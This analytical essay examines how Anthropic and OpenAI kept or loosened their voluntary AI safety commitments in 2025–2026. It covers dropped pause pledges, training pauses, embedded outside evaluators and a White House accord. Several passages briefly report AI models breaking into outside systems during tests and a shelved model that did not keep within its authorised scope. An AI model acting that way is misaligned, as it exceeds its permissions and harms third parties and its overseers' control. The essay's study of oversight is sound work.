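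Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause. In it, Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally". It promises to stay in line with them where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, which is much what the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman would predict.

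| What a model could do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for all developers |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its present safeguards, which it expects to meet the recommendation | Show that individuals and small teams are not much likelier to cause a catastrophe |
| Help expert teams make new and far deadlier weapons | Extend its present safeguards to more uses and advise policymakers | Show the same for well-funded attackers |
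| Do, or greatly speed up, the work of top research teams | Security research, full records of internal development and published reports, with no guarantee of safety | Show the same for teams backed by leading states, for the company's own staff and for the model itself |

The gap between Anthropic's plan and its recommendation widens further down the table. Anthropic expects to meet the recommendation where it already has suitable safeguards, but states no such expectation where safeguards would cost the most. Some of those safeguards may be beyond what any single company can achieve. Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls the highest standard of security against state attackers "currently not possible".

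Anthropic gave three reasons for the change: tests could not show clearly whether a model had passed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a company acting alone would find the later safeguards very hard to achieve. It also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost. In the policy, Anthropic adds that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. Senator Schiff makes much the same argument in support of a licensing law.

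The argument is reasonable, but a company that just did not want to fall behind would make it too. Anthropic also conceded that the situation it described had not yet arisen. It gave up the pledge before it had to choose between pausing and falling behind, because it expected competition to make pausing harmful. Anthropic's revenue was growing fast, so the timing of the decision fits the forfeiture model better than the idea that profits pay for duties.

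The old pledge was also weaker than it sounded, because Anthropic had warned in earlier versions of the policy that it might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. Version 3.0 can therefore be read as stating more frankly what the company had always allowed itself to do. But some employees had described the pledge to outsiders as binding, and people may have trusted the company more as a result.

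In place of the pledge, Anthropic promised to publish a report every three to six months on its models' risks, including any gaps between its safeguards and its recommendations to the industry. It also sets itself public goals, which it says are not hard commitments. According to its log of changes, it had met two of them by April, by launching some security research projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. Launching a project is much easier than succeeding at it, so this is weak evidence that softer goals work. Anthropic replaced a duty of restraint with a duty of candour, which is easier to keep than a duty of restraint when rivals are not bound by the same duty.

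### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, lets the company adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

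This exception is narrower than Anthropic's, because it requires a particular release and a public announcement. But OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the conditions. If every developer had such a clause, the least careful one would set the level of safeguards for all of them. For example, if three developers each spent $100 million on safeguards and a fourth released a similar model after spending $10 million, each of the three could cut its spending to $11 million and still claim to be more protective than the fourth.

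Both companies evidently expected competition to put pressure on their safety rules. But a written exception does not show that a company has lowered its standards. Similarly, American lawyers wrote a larger pro bono duty into their rules after *Bates*, but that did not show that they did more free work.

### Scoring the promises of 2023

In July 2023 the Biden administration published eight voluntary commitments by AI companies, including outside testing, securing models against theft and helping people recognise AI-generated content. Sixteen companies eventually signed.

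Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen companies that made the commitments against detailed criteria, using only what the companies had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, while the average was a little over 50 per cent. On protecting models from theft, the average was 17 per cent and eleven companies scored zero.

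These scores measure disclosure as well as conduct. A company with excellent security that publishes nothing about it would score zero, and it has some reason not to publish. The scores also provide no comparison with the time before the promises or with companies that made none. OpenAI faces some of the strongest competition of the sixteen companies, so its high score does not suggest that competition made it abandon its commitments. However, it also has more staff to document its compliance than a small company does.

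In the summer of 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules on AI, asked a panel of experts to grade seven developers on overall safety. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, and no company got more than a D for its plans to control AI as capable as people. The panel judged mostly from documents and the companies' own answers.

Promises to a government may also lapse when the government changes. After Trump won the 2024 election, a reporter asked the sixteen companies whether they would keep the Biden commitments. Only some said they would, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*. The article also says the companies might have done some of the promised work anyway, which makes it hard to attribute even a good score to the commitments.

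### The pauses of 2026

The best evidence that the duties survived comes from the late summer of 2026, after models at both OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into outside systems during tests. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had taken a two-week pause from some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and had paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks.

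In late September, after further incidents, OpenAI announced a broader pause. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume training its latest models only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Days later, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

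These decisions gave rivals time to catch up. Two weeks is about an eighth of the four-month lag that Epoch AI reports for open models, and a developer's closest rival is usually less than four months away. That a company with close rivals still held back a finished product suggests that competition leaves some room for caution.

But the decisions also served OpenAI's own interests. A business that lets an AI agent use its files and accounts needs the agent to follow its instructions, so GPT-6.1 Astra may have been a poor product as well as a dangerous one. OpenAI might also have had to pay for damage to third parties. A harder test of a public-service duty would be holding back a reliable model that customers wanted, only because it might help a few of them harm strangers. The August pause was short enough for OpenAI to begin releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Both companies described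 their own pauses, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much work stopped.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The two companies kept their promises to different degrees.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that in October the company gave a team from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, what it calls employee-like access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes the terms. Six researchers have office space, company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot block their reports. It can ask them to remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of how its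 models are built, and METR may tell the public what kind of information it removed and whether it agreed with the removal.

METR is the only evaluator with this much access, and some others, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic compared METR's arrangement to bank regulators' practice of placing inspectors permanently in the largest banks. But a bank cannot send its inspectors away, and they work for an authority that can order it to change, while METR can only publish what it finds.

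OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, with four outside groups. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI checking whether models try to undermine the controls on them. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire will help to find faults in models during training, and that its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

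Critics consider this much less than Altman promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of a safety research group, who objects that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators may ask to speak to other staff, that the industry has no standards for such work yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

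Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises OpenAI's choice of evaluators but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI did not mention the pledge and presented the programme as fulfilling a weaker commitment, the White House accord described below. Still, Apollo may tell the public about the limits on its work, so readers of its reports will be able to judge how much it could see.

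Who pays the evaluators matters too, as it did for auditors. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will directly fund its first embedded evaluator, Accenture, which began as Arthur Andersen's consulting arm. Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody who has other significant business with a developer should do this work. Anthropic's criteria require independence, including that evaluators hold no shares in the company. Accenture may well do an honest job, but reporting something embarrassing could put its business relationship with Anthropic at risk. METR does not have that conflict to the same degree.

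### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred term for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers of protection. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an independent outsider check it too, and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

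Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no penalties and no agency supervises it. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord also leaves open who the auditors will be and what they must test. Unlike Sarbanes-Oxley, which created an inspector for financial auditors, the accord creates none for AI auditors.

The signatories first agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that by 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce its controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the board committees "will aim" to meet by then. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft" to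 the agreement.

A promise with a deadline is easier to check than a general one, but a company could still meet this deadline by hiring an accounting firm on 30 December and showing it very little. Anthropic and OpenAI already had outside evaluators when they accepted the deadline, so they can probably meet it without doing much more. It will be more informative to see whom Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX (which owns xAI) appoint, and whether those auditors are allowed to publish.

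### Why the developers acted

Competition alone does not explain this record well. It could explain why Anthropic dropped its pledge in February, but the same companies paused in August and September, when competition was also strong. Competition can also encourage promises. Altman matched Amodei's pledge almost at once, probably in part because OpenAI did not want to look less careful than its closest rival. Outsiders notice a promise sooner than the terms on which a company keeps it, which may be why OpenAI matched the pledge sooner than it matched the access.

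The incidents are the most obvious cause of the pauses, which followed within weeks. Each company had learned something new about its models since the spring. Even a developer that cared only about profits would want to find out why its agents were attacking other people's computers.

The incidents also made government action more likely, so the two causes are hard to separate. Anthropic weakened its policy when, by its own account, Washington had little interest in safety rules. Anthropic and OpenAI took on new duties after the June export controls showed that the government could remove a model from the market. By October the Federal Trade Commission was also investigating the industry. Changes in the likelihood of government action would explain both the February retreat and the autumn promises more easily than competition or staff norms do.

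Mowshowitz points out that nobody had ordered OpenAI to admit evaluators. ITPro thinks political pressure forced the decision, and California did sue OpenAI at about the time of the announcement, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. But OpenAI had said in October that it was already completing the contracts, so the lawsuit cannot have been the original reason. The November elections also came too late. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they gave Democrats, many of whom want stricter rules, at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Fear of the new Congress may have more effect on what developers do next.

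Staff are another possible source of restraint. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that Amodei published his September essay after researchers had left Anthropic and warned publicly about the dangers. Developers compete hard for a small number of researchers, so a researcher who threatens to leave has more influence than most employees. But a researcher can usually change what a company does only by persuading or embarrassing it.

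Communicating with outside evaluators can be risky for employees. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Outsiders cannot judge the dismissals without knowing what the employees shared. But if the remaining staff believe Balesni's account, some will tell evaluators less, even if the account is wrong.

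The last possible cause is confidence, since a company that believes it is ahead can pause without expecting to lose its customers. OpenAI still had a strong product to sell when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had released GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models on the market, only weeks earlier. Anthropic's rule about a significant lead is also consistent with this explanation. Of the evidence in the record, this comes closest to supporting the functionalist bargain, because a lead gives a developer some of the security that protected entry gives a profession. But a company with only an average product might also have shelved an unreliable model.

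### Share sales and computing contracts

Pausing may soon become more expensive. An opinion article in Common Dreams reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade and cannot cancel about 80 per cent of it. Spread evenly over the decade, that part would come to about $41 billion a year, or $800 million a week, whether or not the company trained models. Payments will probably be higher in some years because some of the contracts are shorter than a decade.

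If Anthropic paused training while customers wanted more capacity than it had, it could use the idle computers to serve them, so not all of that money would be wasted. It would lose far more if it paused when demand was weak, or if it also had to withdraw a model from customers. Fixed contracts therefore discourage caution most when a developer is already struggling.

The article also argues that selling shares to the public would give millions of investors a reason to oppose any slowdown. It points to Anthropic's prospectus, which describes a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of product launches as inherent to staying at the frontier. It proposes that Congress require frontier developers to hold a federal licence before they sell shares. The licence would come with a power to order pauses that no computing contract could override.

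Public shareholders may press a company for speed, but so can private investors, and Anthropic dropped its pledge months before it filed to sell shares. OpenAI made its September pause while it was preparing its own listing. A public offering also gives Anthropic a stronger legal duty to describe its risks accurately, because American law makes a company liable to investors for serious false statements in its prospectus. That duty protects people who buy the shares, but it doesn't directly protect people whom a model might harm.

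### How much two years of evidence can prove

Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which are not independent cases. They watch and copy each other, hire from the same small group of researchers, and answer to the same government. There is also no earlier period without competition to compare them with, because AI developers have had close rivals for as long as they have had safety policies. Dutch notaries, by contrast, had charged fixed fees for decades before their market opened.

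OpenAI shelved a model, which disproves the claim that a developer under competition will never hold one back. Anthropic's retreat shows that a company can abandon a costly promise even if its founders worried about safety. Neither case helps to estimate how often a developer would keep a duty, or how much more often it would if it earned more.

Of the four supports of a duty, the record provides the most evidence about fear of losing permission to operate. The developers have no licences to lose, but the export controls of June posed a similar threat. There is also some evidence of internalised norms, mostly from researchers who risked or gave up their jobs. Enforceable law has been tested little, because the states so far mainly require disclosure. It is hard to learn much about rent from companies that still rely heavily on investors' money.

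It should become easier to tell whether developers keep their commitments out of fear or because of a norm. Apollo's four months at OpenAI should end around March 2027. If OpenAI renews the arrangement after public attention has moved on, and gives Apollo more freedom to talk to its staff, that would be better evidence of a norm than admitting evaluators in the month that California sued.
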